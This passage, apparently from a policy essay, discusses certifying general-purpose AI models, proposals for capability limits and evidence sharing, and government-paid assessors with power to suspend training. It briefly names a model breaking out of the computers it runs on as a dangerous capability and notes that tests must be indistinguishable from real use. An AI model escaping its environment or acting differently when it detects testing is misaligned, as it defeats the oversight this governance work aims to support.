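An agency could meet the objection about use by assessing whether a model can do certain dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break out of the computers it runs on. This wouldn't require a list of the model's uses. The objection about endpoints is much stronger, because the agency would still need a test that the model can't distinguish from real use and a limit on acceptable risk, and it has neither. Full certification therefore doesn't yet transfer to general-purpose models.

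Intermediate proposals mostly try to build the missing parts. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence about risk so that standards can develop from it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed shared capability limits that developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not settle the first limit or how developers could pass it. A leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than no bill.

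A government could go further without waiting for an accepted test. It could choose and pay the assessors, give them a legal right to see the evidence during training as well as before release, and let them suspend work when a developer's safety case has a serious gap. The assessors would sometimes be wrong, and each mistaken suspension could delay a developer by weeks. But METR's review of the February risk report shows that assessors can already recognise an inadequate argument, and at present a developer is free to continue despite their objections.
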